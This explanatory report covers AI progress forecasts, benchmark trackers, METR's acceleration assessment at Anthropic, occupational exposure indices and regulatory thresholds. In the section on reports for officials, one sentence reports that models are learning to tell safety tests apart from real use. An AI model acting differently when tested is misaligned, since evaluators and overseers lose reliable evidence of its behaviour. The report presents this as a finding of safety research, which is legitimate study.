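Todd was more optimistic than most about the first two tests, but he still greatly underestimated the results. (LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.) The last forecast is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, which asked about problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

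According to Todd, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI researchers did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own median forecast of frontier AI revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may also prove too high.

Looking up the latest FrontierMath score is not enough to settle Todd's forecast of 32%, because Epoch corrected the test after Todd made it. If the figures refer to the benchmark's first three tiers, errors in the problems limited scores on the old version to about 57%, and a score of 94% on the corrected test would correspond to about 54% on the old one. The forecast was therefore too low on either version, by 22 points on the old one and 62 on the corrected one. Todd's other forecast for the test, 97% in 2030, could not have come true on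 the original problems. To be settled fairly, a forecast should name the version of the test, the number of attempts and the organisation whose score will count.

Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Todd also misread low scores. When test scores follow an S-shaped curve, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of success. A test can therefore be much closer to saturation than a top score of 4% suggests.

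Extending the recent trend beat expert judgement, at least for test scores. Extending the long-run trend produced forecasts that were too slow, and many experts made the same error because they gave that trend too much weight. Judgement had one notable success in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI speeds up its own development. By Todd's account, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. But Todd's review covers only 18 months of unusually fast progress, when any forecaster who expected rapid progress would have scored well, even with poor reasoning.

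### Models that outsiders cannot test

A public tracker can only include models that somebody outside the company can test. If every company kept its models private for the same number of months, the public curve would lag but still have the right slope. But if progress inside the companies accelerates, outsiders will see the acceleration only after the new models come out.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR's staff study its benchmark scores for unreleased models, its figures on training and computing power, and its internal surveys. They also conducted about 15 interviews. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The assessment relies heavily on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to extracts on the blog thezvi, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025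 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader judgement was that the pace had doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Including the unreleased models raised the estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Epoch's public data look flat for part of this period. None of the 16 models it lists with release dates from 12 June to 2 August beat Claude Fable 5.

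Anthropic's internal models make it hard to argue that the company made one large jump with Claude Mythos and then continued at its old pace. As thezvi explains, a reader who saw only the public models could argue this. The difference between a single jump and a faster pace matters more to a forecaster each year. If a company's index normally rises by 14 points a year, a single extra jump of six points gives a total gain of 34 points after two years, while a doubled pace gives 56.

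METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae reports that METR puts AI's share at about 80%, though the estimate is very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Both findings can be partly right, because companies also spend money on things other than training compute. Naam also points out that Anthropic had been behind its rivals, and a company catching up can improve faster than the frontier as a whole.

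Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning in full because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also acknowledged weaknesses in the public part of its reasoning. AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

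Staff impressions are a poor substitute for the missing evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Faster individual work does not speed up a whole company by the same factor, since experiments still take time and compute. In early 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected overall AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

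KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with private data and concluded that the report understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a record of a different kind, which covers internal models and doesn't depend on test questions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* tracks how well its models predict text after *pretraining*, the first and most general stage of training. The model sees a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its *loss*, also called log-perplexity, is

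loss = average of −ln(*p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. OpenAI measures this on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. The later model began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. OpenAI's chart of these losses shows a steep acceleration in 2026.

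This is strong evidence of a change inside OpenAI, but the loss curve would have badly understated progress over the previous three years. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, the ECI of OpenAI's models rose from 126 to 153. Most of that progress came from later stages of training and from reasoning, neither of which improves the loss of the pretrained model. So even if loss starts improving much faster, that doesn't mean AI progress as a whole has sped up by the same amount.

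The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that the amount of test text is small. The blog's author thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely. Changing how text is divided into tokens can also shift the loss without any change in ability, but OpenAI did this in 2024, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so it can't explain a fall in 2026.

OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and in smaller part to automation. That differs from METR's explanation for Anthropic. The companies may differ, and METR studied test scores, which also reflect everything that happens after pretraining.

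Loss is even harder to translate into abilities than the ECI. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says it does not know what they will be. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at the earlier levels either. A straight-line forecast of loss will also fail eventually, because text is never completely predictable. The curve will flatten as loss approaches its unknown minimum, and OpenAI expects each small drop in loss to then represent a larger improvement in the model.

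### From a score to its consequences

People can forecast a test score correctly and still be wrong about its effects. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (May 2025) gives the example of language models that had beaten the human baseline on a reading comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. The article objected to readers who took METR's chart as proof that AI would replace most workers within five years. It argued that the chart was of little use for predicting this, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

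Hanania makes a similar distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, after seeing results from 2026. He writes that people who predicted very rapid AI improvement have clearly been right, which makes the lack of disruption to growth, employment and daily life more puzzling. Todd also sees no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as most forecasters expected. This is weaker evidence about the next five years, since companies may need time to reorganise their work around a new tool.

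Naam argues that automation will be slower, based on how AI performs in actual jobs. Forecasters often estimate a model's time horizon from its ECI score, using a rule of thumb that five points double the 80% horizon. Naam compared these estimates with data from inside AI companies and found that they were 33 times as long as the tasks models could reliably complete at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The original *AI 2027* projections were more than 100 times too long. Part of the gap comes from chaining estimates together. Forecasters use the rule to convert test scores into benchmark hours, then have to assume that an hour of benchmark work is like an hour of office work.

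Whether this gap is growing matters more than its size. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the length of real tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, AI will close the gap in 20 months, and the forecasts were merely early. If it doubles once a year, closing the gap will take five years. Naam believes that real work is following the slower rate, though the evidence so far is only a few months of OpenAI's figures.

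Cotra raises the opposite possibility, that a modest rise in the time horizon could have a very large effect. A project that would take one person a year usually consists of many shorter pieces, which teams already divide among their members. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage the project while others did the pieces, and together they could make progress on work of any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a project rely on a shared understanding that no list of tasks captures. Dividing up a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months. But agents are cheap to run and patient, so the approach could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

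These disagreements lead to very different dates. On METR's site, Thomas Kwa describes a simple eight-parameter model that predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. According to the blog thezvi, a naive extrapolation from METR's Anthropic report puts fully automated AI research less than a year away, in 2027. Kwa published his model in February 2026, before that evidence existed, which may account for some of the difference. Much of the rest depends on how strongly better AI speeds up the research that produces the next model, which no public tracker yet measures directly.

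## How are the records used to estimate effects on jobs?

Economists turn AI test scores into estimates about jobs in three steps. They measure how fast AI is improving on various tests, judge which human abilities each kind of test resembles, and look up how much each occupation depends on those abilities. The result is *occupational exposure*, an estimate of how closely an occupation's abilities or tasks match what AI can do. It does not measure whether AI will replace workers or help them.

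### From video games to surgeons

Six months after EFF opened its tracker, *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2017) described a way to connect the tracker's data to O*NET, the US government's database of the tasks and abilities that each occupation requires. *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2018) is a shorter version that covers advances between 2010 and 2015. The 2017 draft explains the steps in more detail.

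Felten and colleagues first measured how fast the logarithm of the error rate fell on each test, then combined the results into one slope for each of EFF's 16 categories. On ImageNet, for example, EFF's table shows the error rate falling from 28.2% to 2.3% in seven years. Its natural logarithm fell by about 2.5, or 0.36 a year, which means the error rate fell by about 30% a year.

| Category | Slope |
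|---|---|
| Real-time video games | 0.271 |
| Image recognition | 0.230 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.189 |
| Answering questions about images | 0.149 |
| Generating images | 0.093 |
| Speech recognition | 0.081 |
| Abstract strategy games | 0.018 |
| Language modelling | 0.013 |
| Translation | 0.009 |
| Seven other categories | 0 |

The seven categories with zeros have them because EFF had little or no history for those categories, not because AI had made no progress. They include conversation, computer programming and hacking, where AI has since advanced greatly. The slope for language modelling, the technology behind ChatGPT, is about one-twentieth of the slope for video games.

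The authors then linked the categories to O*NET's 52 abilities, which range from written comprehension to trunk strength. Several computer science PhD students helped them fill in the table of links, which the draft calls rudimentary. A later paper prints the rows for the nine categories with measured progress, where each link has a value between 0 and 1. Image recognition has a 1 for near vision and a 0 for trunk strength. Language modelling has a 1 for written comprehension but a 0 for number facility, the ability to do arithmetic.

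Finally, Felten and colleagues weighted each ability by its importance and prevalence in an occupation and added up the results. Airline pilots had the highest estimated exposure, followed by physicists and surgeons. Models and telemarketers had the lowest. Progress in video games, including better scores on Atari games, helps explain the top of this list, because video games had the steepest slope and are the main category linked to physical abilities such as manual dexterity. When they simulated an advance in video games alone, airline pilots and surgeons took the top two places.

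To check the scores, the authors compared them with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) plans to redefine certain occupations. If AI was changing some jobs, their official descriptions should need updating more often. The correlation was positive and statistically significant, but at 0.07 it accounts for only about half of one per cent of the variation. The scores had no significant correlation with changes in employment from 2010 to 2016. Their correlation with wages was -0.17, but the authors warned against reading too much into it.

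### The 2021 score drops the test results

The same three researchers, Felten, Raj and Seamans, released a new measure in 2021, the AI Occupational Exposure score (AIOE). The score, described in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, links ten applications of AI to the same 52 abilities. This time the links came from a survey of workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs.

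Let *xᵢⱼ* be the strength of the link between application *i* and ability *j*. Adding up the links for all ten applications gives the ability's exposure:

*Aⱼ* = Σᵢ *xᵢⱼ*

O*NET rates how important each ability is in an occupation (*I*) and what level of it the work requires (*L*). The occupation's exposure is the average of the ability exposures, weighted by importance times level:

exposure = Σⱼ *Aⱼ* *Lⱼ* *Iⱼ* / Σⱼ *Lⱼ* *Iⱼ*

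Suppose there are only two abilities, written comprehension with an exposure of 0.8 and manual dexterity with an exposure of 0.2. These exposures and the ratings for the two occupations are invented.

| | Editor | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Written comprehension (importance × level) | 5 × 4 = 20 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Manual dexterity (importance × level) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 5 × 6 = 30 |
| Total weight | 24 | 50 |
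| Weighted sum of exposures | 16.8 | 22.0 |
| Exposure | 0.70 | 0.44 |

Without the division in the last step, the surgeon would come out as more exposed than the editor only because surgery demands more of both abilities. The 2017 draft does not mention such a division. If the draft left it out, that would be another reason why highly skilled jobs such as pilot and surgeon topped its list and jobs with modest requirements came last.

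The 2021 ranking looks more like what people now expect. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries are among the most exposed, and dancers and fitness instructors among the least. Seamans (2024) puts slaughterers and meat packers in the 2nd percentile. Both they and surgeons need steady hands, but surgeons rank much higher because they also depend on reasoning and problem-solving.

The AIOE formula uses no test results, so an application counts the same whether AI is improving at it quickly or not at all. One clear advantage is that the formula avoids the old slopes, which would have given language modelling almost no weight just before its biggest advances. But the score cannot rise when AI improves unless someone repeats the survey or adds new applications.

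### A yearly index from 140 benchmarks

*AI Unboxed and Jobs* (Engberg, Görg and colleagues, 2024) returns to using measured progress. Its dynamic AI occupational exposure index (DAIOE) has a value for every occupation in every year from 2010 to 2023, based on 140 benchmarks from EFF and Papers with Code that cover nine applications of AI.

Benchmark scores come as percentages, game points and chess ratings. To make them comparable, Engberg and colleagues first rescale each one so that a constant rate of improvement becomes a straight line. An error rate becomes −ln(error), which rises by 0.693 a year if the error halves every year, whether it falls from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%. They then draw a frontier curve for each benchmark and average the curves' slopes within each application, year by year.

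They use the 2018 table to link applications to abilities, because the 2021 survey was about likely future uses of AI. In the 2018 table, reading comprehension has a link of 1 to written comprehension and 0 to manual dexterity, while video games have a link of 0.25 to written comprehension and 0.75 to manual dexterity. Two hypothetical years illustrate how measured progress affects the results for the editor and the surgeon. In one, errors in reading comprehension halve and nothing else changes. In the other, video games make the same amount of progress.

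| Added exposure | Editor | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Year of progress in reading | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Year of progress in video games | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The editor gains more exposure in the first year and the surgeon in the second. The AIOE would not change in either.

Engberg and colleagues also reduce the exposure of jobs that involve a lot of social interaction, because they expect people in those jobs to be harder to replace with AI. The three most social occupations are clergy, chief executives and counselling psychologists, and the reduction for the most social occupation is 31%. Their reasoning is plausible, but it builds an assumption about replacement into an index intended to be neutral between replacement and assistance. The reduction also changes the rankings. Mathematical technicians are the third most exposed occupation in the DAIOE but only in the 68th percentile of the AIOE,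 probably in part because of the reduction for social jobs.

The rescaling understates gains at the low end of a test. When the best score rises from 2% to 4%, the error rate falls only from 98% to 96%, and the DAIOE's measure of progress rises by 0.02. On the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the odds of success, the same step is a rise of about 0.7. An index based on error rates will therefore hardly register early progress on a very hard test, then rise sharply as the test approaches saturation. The DAIOE also needs a new source of scores, since EFF's notebook and the original Papers with Code no longer collect them.

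The trackers' data have little effect on which occupations rank highest and contribute mainly to measuring the timing of exposure. Engberg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the 2018 scores, which include measured progress, and the 2021 scores, which do not. The DAIOE has a correlation of 0.84 with the 2021 scores. How much an occupation relies on cognitive abilities, physical abilities and social skills explains 93% of the variation in both the 2018 and 2021 scores and 85% in the DAIOE, so these measures mostly separate office work from manual work. A measure by the economist Michael Webb, based on the text of patents, has almost no correlation with any of them.

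### Do exposed occupations lose jobs?

Engberg and colleagues compared the DAIOE with two decades of employment records from about 272,000 firms in Denmark, Portugal and Sweden. They calculated each firm's exposure from the occupations of its staff at the start of the period, then tracked how its workforce changed as AI improved. A positive number means that more exposed firms later employed more of that group than otherwise similar firms did.

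| Group of workers | Denmark | Portugal | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.01 | −0.16* | 0.15* |
| Manual | −1.32* | −0.86* | 0.29* |
| Lower-skilled office, service and sales | −0.02 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| High-skilled white-collar | 1.09* | 0.90* | 0.41* |

(An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.)

Total employment shows no consistent pattern. Without extra weight for large firms, the Swedish estimate for all workers changed from positive to negative. The increase in high-skilled white-collar work remained in all three countries. The index rates mostly these occupations as the most exposed, so the increase is the opposite of what would happen if AI simply replaced workers. But firms that already employed many analysts may have been hiring more of them anyway, and the records end in 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT.

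One result is a reason for caution about the method. Progress in video games was associated with more manual jobs in all three countries. The paper suggests that game technology helps workers control machines remotely. A simpler explanation is that video games are the main application linked to physical abilities, so the firms with the most "video game exposure" are simply those with the most manual workers.

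American data from before ChatGPT were also inconclusive. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* used three measures of exposure to AI, including an earlier one by Felten, Raj and Seamans, to study online job advertisements. Exposed workplaces cut back on hiring for jobs unrelated to AI, but across whole occupations and industries, exposure had no discernible link to employment or wage growth.

More recent studies do find effects. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Dominski and Lee rated occupations against successive stages of AI capability and compared American survey data from around the start of 2023 with data from two years later. Ten extra points of exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points and 0.31 fewer hours of work a week. Those are very large effects. Taken literally, they imply that employment in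 two occupations 50 points apart would diverge by 28 to 42 percentage points within two years. Comparing two dates also can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed, such as the end of the hiring boom in technology.

Klein Teeselink and Carey studied hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries and found that postings in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.1%. They took their exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper led by a team at OpenAI. The paper counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Advertisements change faster than employment, so they may give an early sign of falling employment, but a firm can advertise less without dismissing anyone.

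Frank, Ahn and Moro tested how well exposure scores explain differences in unemployment risk between occupations. No single score explained them well, and some scores pointed in opposite directions. A weighted combination of five explained 29.8% of the variation alone and added 18 percentage points to what education, skills and region explained. Some improvement is inevitable when researchers choose weights that favour the most informative scores, so a stricter test would apply the same weights to later years. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust any conclusion that depends on a single score.

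The 2023 scores have other problems. Yin and colleagues repeated the *GPTs are GPTs* ratings with three newer models as judges and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. To show how outdated the original scores are, Lund and colleagues estimate that the best models are now 26% more capable than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Percentages aren't meaningful on that index, but this one corresponds to about 33 points, more than 1.5 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

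### The US government's exposure categories

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics added AI exposure to the information it publishes alongside its employment projections for 2025 to 2035. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combine five measures to sort 831 occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure.

| Source | What it measures | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans (AIOE) | Links between AI applications and abilities | Theoretical |
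| *GPTs are GPTs* | Whether a language model could halve the time a task takes | Theoretical |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | The same question, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge | Theoretical |
| Anthropic | Use of Claude for work, matched to tasks | Observed |
| Microsoft | Use of Copilot, matched to work activities | Observed |

The five sources use different scales, so the BLS converts each score into a percentile rank. It then takes the median of each occupation's theoretical ranks and the median of its observed ranks. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and observed ranks of 0.6 and 0.2 gets medians of 0.7 and 0.4. A clustering program then groups occupations with similar pairs of medians. The BLS estimated 211 of the 4,155 ranks because some sources do not cover every occupation.

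Frank and colleagues' findings are a good reason to combine measures, and evidence of actual use helps to check speculation. But Anthropic counts a task only if *GPTs are GPTs* rated it as one that AI could speed up, so errors in the theoretical ratings can carry over into the observed ones. Neither company's data reveal the user's occupation, so when a plumber asks Claude to explain a contract, the request counts towards legal work.

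Percentile ranks also don't show how much occupations' overlap with AI grows as AI improves. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation, each would keep its rank and category. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges that the theoretical measures assume AI abilities from no later than mid-2023, and it warns that the categories are not forecasts of employment, wages, productivity or adoption. A student can still use the categories to compare how much different careers overlap with AI.

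### Testing AI on paid work

A more direct approach is to give AI the kind of work that people are paid to do. Two benchmarks that do this came out in October 2025, and their first results differed greatly.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. The best models were already approaching the quality of experts' work, and their scores had been rising at a roughly steady rate.

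In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on complete freelance projects, such as animated advertisements, architectural plans and data analysis. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours, and many require specialised software for 3D models, video or sound. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it, so work that falls slightly short counts as a failure.

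The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* has the latest results, from July 2026.

| Agent | Acceptable projects | Approximate number out of 240 | Usual budget per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (at launch) | 2.5% | 6 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | $150 |

The sixfold increase in less than a year is only partly due to better models. The testers also raised the budgets, gave the agents better tools and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Fable 5 had five times the original budget. The table has no scores for GPT-6 Astra or any later model, so it does not cover the current frontier.

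In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported results on a second version of GDPval, which has longer projects from fields such as consulting and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the models OpenAI tested, 6.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released 220 tasks from the original GDPval, but the second version is internal, so outsiders can't check the results the company reports for its own models.

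Grading is the main obstacle to running these tests often. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. On newer models, it passed far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people had passed 6.3%. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator rather than from its own crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and today's agents are still weak at using the software needed to do so.

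The index can also be used to test METR's time horizon outside software. If longer tasks were harder for AI, success rates should fall as the time a person needs rises. On these projects, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs a person can do quickly, such as transcribing music. This is strong evidence against using a time horizon from programming to predict when AI will take over remote work in general.

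A model can earn most of the marks on a task without doing acceptable work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch's own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the available marks. Hong found that even their successors fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. An employer who has to find and fix what a model got wrong may save much less than 65% of the labour.

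### Why exposure does not predict job loss

Even a perfect measure of what AI can do in each occupation would leave out most of what determines employment.

The same AI ability can replace one worker and help another. Engberg and colleagues give the example of searching through past legal cases. Lawyers who do the searching themselves become more productive, because AI frees them for the parts of a case that need judgement, but assistants who do it for them may lose their jobs. Klein Teeselink and Carey found a related difference in the job advertisements they studied. They saw no sign of job losses where automation removed the simpler parts of a job and raised the expertise it required, but wages stagnated and jobs disappeared where it lowered the required expertise. An exposure score would be the same in both cases if the share of automated tasks were the same.

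Adding up separate tasks can also miss how they fit together. Demirer and colleagues, whose work Lund and colleagues summarise, model a job as a sequence of steps. AI is most useful when it can do several neighbouring steps without handing the work back to a person. Two jobs in which AI can do half the steps may therefore have very different prospects, depending on whether those steps are next to each other.

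Employers also have to adopt the technology, and exposure scores don't measure whether they will. In 2021 about 24% of Danish firms with at least ten employees used AI, compared with 10% of Swedish ones, although an accountant has the same exposure score in both countries. Cost is one reason not to adopt AI. If Fable 5 used its full $150 budget on every Remote Labor Index project, each acceptable result would cost about $950, while the median project paid a freelancer $200. Actual spending was probably lower, and a client could save money by giving AI only the kinds of project it does well, but somebody would still have to check the work. Workers' wishes also matter. Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 workers about 844 tasks and found some that AI could do but the workers did not want to hand over.

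The effect on jobs also depends on demand. Suppose that 100 translators each translate one book a month, and AI halves the time a book takes. If publishers still want 100 books a month, they need only 50 translators. If lower prices lead them to order 150 books, they need 75. If they order 250, they need 125, so employment grows by a quarter even though the occupation has very high exposure to AI. To predict which will happen, a forecaster needs to know how publishers and readers respond to lower prices, which no AI benchmark measures.

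## How do governments and AI companies use the records?

Governments and AI companies use records of AI progress to inform officials, to decide which models fall under a legal rule, and to check whether a company has reached a limit it set for itself. Each use has a documented case, but there is little evidence that a public tracker's numbers have changed a decision. The clearest example of a decision based on measured ability is Anthropic's restriction of a model in April 2026, which relied on the company's own tests.

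### Reports for officials

The International AI Safety Report is meant to give governments a shared account of what AI can do. Countries at a summit in Bletchley, England, asked for it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and had full control over its content. Its advisory panel has members nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

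The series relies on benchmark results to show how fast AI is improving. In October 2025, the chair, Bengio, and two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, published an early update because a yearly report was too slow, as they explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from about 5% to 25% since January, and the best on FrontierMath from about 10% to 25%.

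Even the updated figures soon went out of date. Within a year, the best FrontierMath score was 94% on the corrected test. Errors in the original problems had also limited how high a model could score, so the 25% reported to officials was closer to half of the attainable score.

How a report presents a measure can matter as much as the measure's age. The October update told officials that AI could complete software tasks of over two hours at a 50% success rate. The February 2026 edition put the figure at about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, in a passage that barnoldlaw (2026) quotes in *AI Safety*. The February edition refers to tasks that AI can "reliably" complete, which probably means METR's 80% time horizon. METR's 50% horizon had risen to about five hours by then, but someone who read both reports might conclude that AI had got worse. Both figures are defensible,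 but they give officials very different impressions of AI.

The February edition also warns that models are learning to tell safety tests apart from real use, which makes test results less reliable (Fattahi, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators use levels instead of scores to rate AI in nine areas, such as language, creativity, vision and handling objects. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* explains that level 1 covers tasks widely considered solved, while level 5 means performance equal to a human's in real situations. A group of 30 AI researchers, psychologists, labour economists and assessment specialists reviews benchmark results and chooses the level whose description fits best. The OECD publishes the reasons for each rating and describes what AI would need to do to reach the next level.

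Officials can understand "level 3 in language" without knowing any benchmark, and the OECD doesn't have to change the scale when a test is saturated. But levels hide small improvements, and equal steps needn't mean equal progress, as with the ECI. Expert judgement also takes time. The first ratings cover systems released up to the end of 2024, and the OECD acknowledges that it left reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 for the next edition. Those models did the most to speed up progress on benchmarks.

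The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* says the indicators should let policymakers check technology leaders' claims for themselves. So far, their best-documented use is in further research. The OECD (2026) mapped the indicators to occupations to estimate their exposure to AI, much as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics did with its exposure categories.

It is hard to show that either project has changed a policy. A press release in Vietnam Investment Review (2026) announced that the International AI Safety Report's findings would inform discussions at a summit, but that is a statement of intent. These sources don't document any case of a minister acting differently after reading a benchmark score, though it may have happened.

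### A legal threshold for powerful models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains that such a model may count as risky before anyone knows how people will use it. Its provider must address dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

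A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 of the Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb estimates that number as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 10 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ to train on 20 trillion, which is above it.

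The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, based on criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, including the model's size, training data, number of users, and results on benchmarks and evaluations. The Annex mentions how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use, but sets no minimum score and names no benchmark. A panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a model that may qualify. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* reports that the panel has 60 members.

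Training compute is easier to write into law than a test score because a company can calculate it before training starts and know which duties to expect. Test scores aren't available until the model exists and, unlike training compute, they depend on the prompt, the scaffold and the number of attempts.

If a law relies on a benchmark score, a later correction to the benchmark can change what that score means. Suppose the EU had set the threshold at 50% on the original first three tiers of FrontierMath, where errors limited even a perfect model to about 57%. A model that scored 45% would have fallen below the threshold, although it could solve about 79% of the error-free problems. When Epoch corrected the test, lawyers would have had to argue about which version counted.

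A simple count works well in another EU law, the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission gives extra duties to online services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million. Roblox, a gaming platform, qualified with an estimated 46.6 million. A benchmark score that close to a threshold would be much easier to dispute.

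Compute doesn't measure ability. Bengio and colleagues noted in their October update that the past year's gains had come largely without bigger training runs, and that this mattered for regulation. A developer with better methods could build a dangerous model using fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The benchmarks in Annex XIII are useful mainly because they allow the Commission to act on such a model.

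No benchmark result is publicly known to have decided a designation yet. The leading models probably all exceed the compute threshold, so the Commission has had little need to rely on scores. Its new powers face their first test over incidents at AI laboratories rather than benchmark scores, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

### Anthropic's search for an acceleration

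Anthropic has used an index derived from a public tracker to check one of its own commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' tests and risks, gives two ways to reach the threshold. A model could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. Anthropic interprets the second condition as a sustained doubling, attributable to AI, in the pace of progress.

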